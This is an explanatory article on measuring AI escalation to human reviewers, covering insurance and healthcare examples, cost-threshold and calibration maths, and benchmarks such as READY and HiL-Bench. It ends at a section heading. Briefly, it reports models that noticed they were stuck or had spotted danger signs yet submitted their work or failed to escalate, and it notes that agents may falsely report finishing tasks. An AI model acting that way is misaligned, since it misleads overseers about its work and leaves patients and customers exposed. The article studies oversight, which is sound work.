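# Measuring whether deployed AI systems know which cases to escalate to humans

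## What does it mean for a system to know which cases to escalate?

Escalation means passing a case to a person instead of acting on it. Any automated system that works through a stream of cases, such as insurance claims, loan applications or patient records, either escalates or acts on each one, whether by explicit choice or by default. Research papers often call escalation deferral or abstention. An older literature calls it rejection, meaning that the system declines to decide the case.

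When a dog owner in Germany sends a vet's bill to the insurer Allianz, software reads the uploaded invoice, and AI models compare entries such as the invoice date and policy number with the policy data. If everything fits, the system can pay within hours, with no employee involved. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a human expert. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet claims took the fully automated route in 2025. That figure measures how much work the system does alone. It is harder to measure whether the claims that reached employees were the ones that needed them.

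### The four outcomes

An exception is a case that the system would handle wrongly on its own or that a rule reserves for a person. There are four possible outcomes, because each case is either an exception or not, and the system either escalates it or does not. The invented counts below show these outcomes for a stream of 1,000 claims.

| | Escalated | Handled alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exception** | 60 (caught exceptions) | 40 (missed exceptions) | 100 |
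| **Not an exception** | 140 (unnecessary escalations) | 760 (correctly handled alone) | 900 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The basic measures all come from this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Share of all cases that the system escalates | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Coverage | Share of all cases that the system handles alone | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
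| Escalation recall | Share of all exceptions that the system escalates | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Escalation precision | Share of escalated cases that are exceptions | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the cases the system handles alone | 32 / 800 = 4% |

Selective risk depends on how many of the 40 missed exceptions the system decided wrongly, which the first table doesn't show. Suppose it decided 32 wrongly and 8 correctly, but had no authority to decide those 8. The 8 count against recall but not against selective risk.

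Coverage and selective risk are the standard pair of measures in machine learning. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define coverage as the probability that the system accepts a case, and selective risk as the expected loss on the cases it accepts. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses the same definitions. If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate on accepted cases. A loss that depends on the size of the error can give a 2,000 euro mistake more weight than a 20 euro one.

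"Knows which cases to escalate" therefore describes a system's behaviour. The system catches most of the exceptions without escalating so many other cases that the exceptions get lost among them. In live use, employees normally see only the 200 escalated claims, and they can't tell which of those escalations were necessary without a record of what the system would have done alone. Finding the 40 missed exceptions requires an audit sample, in which a person checks randomly chosen claims that the system handled alone. Allianz staff regularly check samples of the automated pet claims, according to the company's *Top questions and answers on responsible use of AI* (2026).

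### Grounds for escalation

Most of the research concerns cases the system is likely to get wrong. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides these by cause. Some cases are ambiguous because the recorded facts do not settle the answer, as when two invoices have identical entries but the policy covers only one of the treatments. More training data of the same kind will not help with those. Other cases are novel, too unlike the training data for the model's output to be reliable. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give the example of a model trained on lung scans from before 2019, which had no cases of COVID-19 to learn from. The distinction matters for measurement because many common models estimate only how likely each answer is, not whether the case resembles the training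 data, so their confidence scores can pick up ambiguity and miss novelty.

A limit of authority applies even when the system is almost certainly right. In Australia, Allianz uses AI agents on claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, and sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a stricter arrangement for these claims, in which a person makes every payment decision, even for 250 Australian dollars' worth of food. Some such limits are now law. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly allowed health insurers to use AI to help with reviews, including fast approvals, but required a licensed clinician or similarly qualified professional to approve any denial based on medical necessity. Iowa's version took effect in July 2026. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, it permits AI in the first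 review of a treatment request but forbids it as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading one.

The affected person may also ask for a human, or have a right to one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or other significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions based on consent, a contract or legal authorisation, but a company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Allianz promises its pet insurance customers access to a human contact at all times. Once a customer has used such a right, a rule reserves the case for a person, so the case counts as an exception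 however good the automated decision was.

Each of these grounds for escalation needs its own measurement. An auditor can check from the logs whether a system respected a limit of authority or a customer's request for a person, without working out the right decision on the claim. Counting likely errors takes more work, because someone has to establish the right answer first. Ignoring a customer's request for a person is a failure to escalate even when the system's confidence score is high.

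### Rules, thresholds and models that choose

The simplest way to decide is to use a fixed rule, such as escalating every claim above 500 dollars or every invoice without a policy number. Rules work well for limits of authority and customers' requests, because people can write these conditions down in advance. They are less precise at catching likely errors, since a small claim that looks complete can still be wrong.

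The system gives each case a score, called a routing signal, and escalates any case whose score falls below a threshold. The signal may be the probability a model assigns to its preferred answer, the agreement among several models, or the confidence a language model states in words. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold assumes the score is equally reliable for every kind of case. If a model's confidence is less reliable for surgery invoices than for vaccinations, designers can set a separate threshold for each or correct the score so that one threshold works for both.

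Designers can also let a language model decide whether to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this in two steps. A model first made a prediction, for example whether a lender had approved a loan application. It then received its own prediction and had to either implement it or escalate. Nobody sets a threshold, so an observer has to infer one from the model's behaviour, and the inferred thresholds varied widely between models. The paper also points out that an agent makes the same choice whenever it calls a tool or commits a change without asking, so even a system with no explicit escalation option has an escalation policy.

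### The cost rule

The threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machine recognition of characters, published in 1957 and 1970. A machine can reject an unclear character instead of guessing. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule for two possible answers, which is to reject a case if the probability of the more likely answer is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Raising it produces more rejections and fewer errors.

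The derivation takes a few lines. Let a review cost *c*, let an error cost *w*, and let *p* be the probability that the system's decision on this case is right. A correct decision costs nothing. Then:

- acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average;
- escalating costs *c*;
- escalating is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*) × *w*, that is, when ***p* < 1 − *c*/*w***.

If a review costs 10 dollars and an error costs 200 dollars, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95, where acting and escalating have the same expected cost. If the system has a 0.90 chance of deciding a claim correctly, the expected cost of error is 20 dollars, so the 10 dollar review is worth buying. At 0.97 the expected cost is 6 dollars, so the system should act.

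To apply the rule, a system only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference to the decision whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. For a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so escalation is never worthwhile if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

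The rule assumes a reviewer success rate, the probability that a person resolves an escalated case correctly, of 1. A reviewer who sometimes errs makes escalation less valuable, which lowers the threshold. The rule also assumes that every error costs the same, which is often unrealistic. If wrongly refusing a claim costs 2,000 dollars, including the harm to the customer, the threshold for refusals rises to 0.995. At that threshold, the rule comes close to the Australian practice of sending every potential rejection to a handler.

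Organisations that cannot put a price on an error can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and have the system handle as many cases as possible beneath it. Or they can start from the number of cases their staff can review and minimise selective risk at that coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost rule, differing only in how they find the cut-off for expected loss. The system accepts cases below the cut-off and escalates those above it, and may choose at random for cases exactly on it.

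### Calibration and the choice of threshold

The arithmetic above uses the true probability of being right, but a live system has only an estimate of it. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated system correctly decides 90% of the claims it marks 0.90.

A system that is consistently overconfident by five points marks a claim 0.95 when the true figure is 0.90. With the threshold still at 0.95, it acts on every claim whose true probability is 0.90 or more, so the effective threshold is 0.90. If 100 claims have true probabilities spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95, the system should escalate all of them, for 1,000 dollars. Instead it acts on them, makes 7.5 errors on average, and costs its owner 1,500 dollars. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that, in general, a steady bias moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias,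 and expected cost grows with the bias in either direction. With five points of underconfidence, the effective threshold here would rise to 1.00, and the system would escalate every claim with any chance of error.

Good calibration does not by itself produce good decisions. A perfectly calibrated system whose threshold is set too low, at 0.70, will pay a claim marked 0.80, accepting an expected loss of 40 dollars to avoid a 10 dollar review. A calibrated system's confidence can also be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. If a model is right on 90% of claims and marks every one of them 0.90, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will escalate either all of the claims or none of them.

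A system that ranks cases well but reports the wrong confidence is easier to fix. If an operator knows that the system is always underconfident by five points, lowering the threshold to 0.90 gives the right decisions. Franc and colleagues showed that the score only has to rank cases correctly by risk. The operator must then find the cut-off from cases with known outcomes, because comparing the raw score with 1 − *c*/*w* no longer works. Errors that vary across cases are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case.

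In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both faults together. They gave language models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. This is the cost rule in another form, and a penalty of 19 corresponds to a threshold of 0.95. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. The researchers then decided for each model when to abstain, by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised all ten models' average scores at high penalties. All ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was far too high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the models.

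*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention in four models. The models' stated confidence was less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated scores taken from their internal probabilities. A model can abstain more often when its confidence is low and still apply the same threshold however serious an error would be.

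A system can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular groups of cases. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an actual accuracy of 78%, close to the 80% estimated from how often it escalated. But the estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. If the model received more of those comments and fewer of those loan applications, it would become overconfident on average even if the model itself stayed the same. That would be one form of drift, a change over time in which cases a system escalates or in how well escalation catches exceptions.

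## What do benchmarks of escalation measure, and what have they found?

A benchmark is a set of test cases with known answers, so researchers can count missed exceptions directly. In live use, they have to audit a sample of cases to estimate that number. Some benchmarks test whether a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Others test whether the system chooses sensibly between acting and escalating, or how well the system and a human reviewer do together. A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

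### The risk-coverage curve

A single threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible coverage. To draw it, a researcher ranks the test cases from highest to lowest confidence, then calculates the error rate if the system handles only the top case, then the top two, and so on down the list.

The table does this for two invented systems that each decide ten claims. System A gets seven right and system B gets nine.

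| Rank by confidence | Coverage | A's decision | A's selective risk | B's decision | B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | wrong | 20.0% | wrong | 20.0% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 16.7% | right | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 14.3% | right | 14.3% |
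| 8 | 80% | right | 12.5% | right | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | wrong | 22.2% | right | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 30.0% | right | 10.0% |

If system A handles the eight claims it is most confident about and escalates the other two, it gets one of the eight wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. An owner who can accept a 15% error rate would let it handle those eight. Escalating more claims does not always lower the error rate. At 50% coverage, A handles only five claims but still makes the same mistake, so its error rate rises to 20%.

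### AURC and AUROC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the average of the selective risks in a column, which is 0.116 for A and 0.085 for B. Papers compute AURC slightly differently, so two figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same method. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, joins the points with straight lines and averages the height of the line, which would give 0.112 for A.

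Suppose staff have time to review two claims out of ten, and each system escalates the two it is least confident about. Both of A's escalated claims were mistakes that a reviewer could correct, so its escalation precision is 100%. B had decided both of its escalated claims correctly, so its precision is zero and the reviews achieved nothing. Each system is left with one error among the remaining eight claims. B has the better (lower) AURC only because it makes fewer mistakes in the first place. According to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), two factors determine AURC: the model's base error rate and the ranking quality of its scores.

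AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right decision has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, of which 18 are in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.86. B has nine pairs, of which four are in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.44. Random confidence scores would average 0.5.

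The same thing happens with real systems. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed AURC and AUROC for 16 AI systems on clinical audits. AURC followed accuracy closely, with a correlation of −0.80, while AUROC was almost unrelated to it, at −0.12. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC, at 0.711, but was right on only 66.4% of audits. GPT-5.5 had a lower AUROC, at 0.652, but was right on 75.7% of audits and had a clearly better AURC, 0.172 against 0.219. Even the best system's signal ranked a right audit above a wrong one only about 71% of the time.

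AURC also weights confident mistakes heavily. In the example, the error at rank 5 raises the selective risk at six of the ten coverage levels, while an error at rank 10 raises it at only one. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this weighting as excessive. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) focuses on low coverage, where confident mistakes matter most, so it keeps a measure from the same family.

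A common correction is to subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same decisions would give. This leaves 0.051 for A and 0.075 for B, which puts A ahead. But *Overcoming Common Flaws* notes that the corrected figure still depends on accuracy. Reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side, as READY does, is safer.

### The thresholds that models choose for themselves

Language models often decide for themselves how much risk of error to accept before escalating, and neither AURC nor AUROC measures that decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it in April 2026 for eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. In the main tasks, the models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved an application, whether readers rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a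 viewer preferred.

Each case came with a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For example, the prompt might state that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. The researchers plotted how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line to the results. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed an escalation rate of 50%.

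These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. The models weren't told the cost of an error or a review. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91% makes sense if an error costs about 11 times as much.

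Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size, though eight models are too few to rule out a pattern. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, 81% against 56%, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points below that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, so a single threshold only roughly summarizes their behavior.

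The researchers then removed the accuracy figure, so each model had to rely on its own estimate. They inferred that estimate by finding the point on the model's line with the same escalation rate. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the figure, and its line reached 30% at an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its self-estimate. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type, or 66%. Averages could hide these errors, as they did for GPT-5-mini, whose errors on loans and Wikipedia comments offset each other. Overconfident models did not always escalate too little. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but still escalated readily because its threshold was so high.

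DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told each model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also tried letting the models reason more. The table shows how often each model's decision to answer or escalate matched this threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
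|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

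But the model had only learned to use an accuracy figure supplied to it. When the researchers left the figure out, performance on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Those guesses did little harm when errors were penalized very lightly or very heavily, because the right choice was the same for a wide range of accuracies. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure mattered, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

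The scoring also limits the result, because the right choice depended on accuracy across a whole group of cases, such as applicants with high credit scores, rather than on whether the model had got the particular application wrong. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to identify any wrong decision within a group. To use this method in live work, an organisation would need checked outcomes for each type of case to supply a true accuracy figure.

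### READY: testing the system and the reviewer together

Unlike Chow's cost rule, READY, which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, allows for reviewers who make mistakes. It defines reliability as the share of all cases that end correctly, whether the system or a person finishes them:

**reliability = coverage × accuracy on cases handled alone + escalation rate × reviewer success rate**

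The 750 test cases are audits of hospital records. In one scenario, the system must establish whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard, and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states its confidence as a percentage, which is used to decide whether to escalate the audit. The researchers assumed that reviewers would succeed on 90% of escalated audits, but no clinician reviewed them.

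The test has five steps:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
2. On the first half, find the threshold that escalates the fewest cases while giving an estimated reliability at least five points above the target.
3. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the second half.
4. Calculate a lower bound on reliability from the second half, at 95% confidence and given the assumed reviewer.
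5. Pass the system only if the lower bound reaches the target.

The five-point margin in step 2 guards against a threshold that looks good on the first half by luck. Across the 16 systems and a range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed with the margin and 46% without it. If a system fails, its threshold can't be adjusted using the second half and then retested on it, because those cases would no longer be a fair test. READY also has rules for when a changed system needs retesting.

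The table shows four of the systems at a target of 76%. The accuracy and AUROC figures come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

| System | Accuracy with no review | AUROC | Escalation rate | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
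| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by escalating everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the audits it kept (0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856). GPT-5.4 kept fewer audits and was right on only about 78% of them, so its confidence was a less reliable indicator of its mistakes.

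The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed reviewer. If reviewers succeed 80% of the time, the two systems would have to escalate 41.6% and 68.8% of cases. With perfect reviewers, the figures are 25.6% and 27.2%. Each escalation to a weak reviewer adds little reliability, so a system with a poor routing signal has to escalate many more cases to compensate. The gap also depends on the definition of success. It narrowed to 41.6% against 46.9% when the researchers also counted an audit as a failure if the system reached the correct verdict but made a serious procedural error along the way.

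GLM-5.2 failed because it escalated too little. It had the best AURC of all 16 systems, and its estimated reliability was just above the target. But it handled 89% of the audits alone, so its reliability depended almost entirely on its own accuracy, and 375 cases were too few to establish that this accuracy was high enough. Raising the reviewers' success rate from 90% to 100% would have added only about one point, which was not enough to pass, because they saw only 11% of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points in step 2, with an escalation rate of 32.0%.

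Gemini-3.1-Pro had a different problem because it used only five confidence values across the 375 audits in the first half. Audits with the same value fall on the same side of any threshold, so there were few thresholds to choose from, and only sending every case to a person met the requirement. It therefore passed nominally, with exactly the 90% reliability that the researchers had assumed for the human reviewers.

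Coarse confidence values also make it unreliable to compare systems by their escalation rates at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had better AURC and AUROC. But Qwen had to escalate 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

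They also tested a cruder policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, whatever the system's confidence, and used a confidence threshold for the rest. Averaged over all systems and targets, this policy escalated slightly fewer cases than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no verdicts, but the systems' stated confidence fell by far less. The policy therefore accounted for a drop in accuracy that the confidence scores mostly did not reflect. It would stop working if indeterminate verdicts became more reliable, and using the rule would not reveal the change.

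### Missing, stale and contradictory records

The cases in READY do not change while the system works on them, but in a clinic new facts arrive, and some conflict with the existing record. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, built 400 invented episodes to test how systems handle this. They wrote 40 scenarios, such as a patient messaging about a surgical wound, and worded each in two ways. They then made five versions of each wording: a clean one, one with a vital fact missing, one with an outdated summary, one with contradictory information, and one in which a warning sign arrived after the request.

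Five small open models each had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. They were instructed to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and warned that missed escalations were worse than unnecessary ones. The table shows how often each model chose an acceptable action.

| Model | Clean | Missing | Stale | Contradictory | Late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% |
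| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% |

Across all versions, the models missed between 32% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 97% (Qwen3-1.7B) of the escalations that the benchmark required. None of the episodes with a missing fact required escalation, so low scores on those episodes mostly came from models answering when they should have asked for clarification. Contradictions lowered the three Qwen models' scores, but outdated summaries had little effect. Overall scores can mislead. Gemma, for example, tended to ask for clarification whatever the situation, so it scored well when a fact was missing and badly when the record was complete.

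In many of the failures, the model chose a milder action than escalation, often after identifying the danger in its stated reasons. Llama asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that required escalation and escalated in only 10%. In one episode, Gemma received a routine request for thyroid medication, and then a report that the patient had palpitations, tremor and weight loss. It identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but still asked for clarification.

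Zheng and colleagues tuned a policy that escalated only when a model's stated confidence was low, and it brought no improvement for any of the five models. A controller that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing facts and danger worked better. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but it also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not need it.

However, the controller depended on exact wording. Its detectors caught all 30 phrases they were written to find, but none of 30 paraphrases. They recognised "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term for it. One pattern meant to detect mentions of a numb arm also matched "pharmacy, lot number".

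These results come from small models. The labels reflect one author's view of when to escalate, and no clinician checked them. The 400 episodes are variations on only 40 situations. Comparing versions of the same episode is more informative than the exact percentages, because only the state of the record changes between versions.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also escalate part of a task by asking a question and then carrying on. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled 1,131 pieces of information the agent needed. In one database task, the agent had to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" meant. The agent could ask a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing fact only if the question targeted it.

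The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures that resemble escalation precision and recall. Question precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and blocker recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

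In April 2026, the four models tested completed 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the information at the start, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14% of the gaps in database tasks and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Similarly, models in the healthcare episodes recognised a problem and did not act on it.

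The gaps became visible only as the work went on. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude's tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. A test that shows a model the whole problem at the start would not measure this ability to find gaps while working. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for useful questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. It found more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

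Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April, scored 38.3. Its score in the original paper was 24%, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but the order of the models on the current leaderboard leaves little doubt that newer models have improved.

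### What a benchmark holds fixed

Benchmarks need an answer key, and in these studies the key is sometimes only somebody's judgement. For example, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju scored loan predictions against a lender's decisions, which may have been wrong. In live use, there is usually no answer key for the cases the system handled alone. An agent may even report that it finished a task when it did not, which a benchmark's own checks would reveal.

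The mix of cases is fixed too, and exceptions are usually far more common in a test than in ordinary work. Nearly a third of the healthcare test episodes required escalation. With Qwen3-1.7B, the controller caught 84% of those and wrongly escalated about 15.5% of the rest, so its precision, the share of its escalations that were needed, was about 71%. If only 2% of cases in a real clinic required escalation and the 84% and 15.5% rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 cases the controller would catch 17 of the 20 exceptions and escalate 152 others unnecessarily. Its precision would fall to about 10%. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for a customer-service agent's handoffs, but the testing was built on synthetic scenarios, so precision could also be lower in ordinary work.

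Benchmarks replace the human reviewer with an assumption or a program. READY assumes that every escalated audit has the same 90% chance of a correct result, and HiL-Bench uses a simulated human who is always available. Real reviewers do better with some escalations than others. In a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that staff who took over after a technical failure maintained the usual service quality, although the chats took 19% longer. Staff were much less effective once the customer had become upset.

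Benchmarks also don't model a backlog of cases awaiting review. At GPT-5.4's threshold in READY, clinicians would have to review 392 of every 1,000 audits. The formula assumes they review the last as quickly and accurately as the first, even if they have fallen behind. Decisions in these tests have no later effects either. A wrongly refused customer doesn't complain or return with a new claim, and a bad entry doesn't corrupt the records used in the next case.

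Finally, each result is for a particular model version, and those versions are soon out of date. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models had succeeded the GPT-5 models tested in these studies, Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded Gemini-3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 had succeeded GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 had succeeded Opus 5. These newer models all score higher than their predecessors on HiL-Bench, which is good evidence that they ask better questions. But HiL-Bench does not use stated confidence, so the scores don't show whether the models' confidence has become a better guide to which cases to escalate.

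## Why does the escalation rate not show whether the right cases were escalated?

A company running a live system usually has a log of what the system did but no record of which cases it should have escalated. The escalation rate is the easiest figure to get from the log, but it only measures the share of cases that went to staff. A system that escalated the same number of cases at random would have the same rate.

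### Two systems with the same rate

Suppose systems A and B each handle 10,000 cases and escalate 3,200 of them (32%). Suppose also that 500 of the cases are exceptions, all of which either system would decide wrongly. A escalates 450 of the exceptions. B escalates 160, which is 32% of them and the average number it would catch by choosing cases at random.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
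| Exceptions escalated | 450 | 160 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 2,750 | 3,040 |
| Missed exceptions | 50 | 340 |
| Correctly handled alone | 6,750 | 6,460 |
| **Escalation rate** | 3,200 / 10,000 = 32% | 3,200 / 10,000 = 32% |
| **Escalation recall** | 450 / 500 = 90% | 160 / 500 = 32% |
| **Escalation precision** | 450 / 3,200 = 14.1% | 160 / 3,200 = 5.0% |
| **Selective risk** | 50 / 6,800 = 0.7% | 340 / 6,800 = 5.0% |

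Both systems send 3,200 cases for human review, but B leaves almost seven times as many errors as A. B's selective risk equals its error rate without escalation, so its routing signal contributed nothing. A's precision of 14.1% is close to the maximum of 15.6%, which a perfect system would reach if its 3,200 escalated cases included all 500 exceptions.

### What a live log contains

Normally only the escalated cases get a label, meaning a reviewer's finding on whether the case was an exception. System A's log therefore looks like this:

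| | Escalated | Handled alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exception** | 450 | ? | ? |
| **Not an exception** | 2,750 | ? | ? |
| **Total** | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |

The company can estimate precision from the first column alone, but recall and selective risk both depend on the number of exceptions in the second column.

Precision doesn't measure recall. B's log would look the same if the stream had contained only 160 exceptions and B had caught them all. A's log would look the same if the stream had contained about 1,406 exceptions and A had escalated a random 32% of cases, which would include about 450 of those exceptions. So the system with lower precision could be the one that caught every exception.

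If nothing is known about the unreviewed cases, anywhere from none to all of them could be exceptions. That gives the worst-case bounds on recall:

**caught exceptions / (caught exceptions + cases handled alone) ≤ recall ≤ 100%**

The lower bound on recall is 450 / 7,250, or 6.2%, for A and 160 / 6,960, or 2.3%, for B. These bounds assume that the system got all 6,800 cases it handled alone wrong, which nobody would expect of a working system but the log can't rule out. Reviewing the escalated cases more carefully won't narrow the range, but a limit on selective risk would. If the company knew that at most 1% of the cases A handled alone were wrong, A could have missed no more than 68 exceptions, and its recall would be at least 87%. Finding such a limit requires labels from the second column, which random audits could provide.

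Comparing the recall of two systems is easier than measuring the recall of one. Suppose A and B are the same model with different escalation rules, and staff review every case that either rule selects from the same 10,000. If A catches 450 exceptions and B catches 160, A's recall is 2.8 times B's, because the total number of exceptions is the same for both, though unknown. B's recall can't be above 36% (160/450), because the 10,000 cases include at least the 450 exceptions that A caught. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a related result for randomised trials in which people decide with or without AI advice. The trial can identify the difference in performance between the two groups even though many outcomes remain unseen.

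### Verification bias

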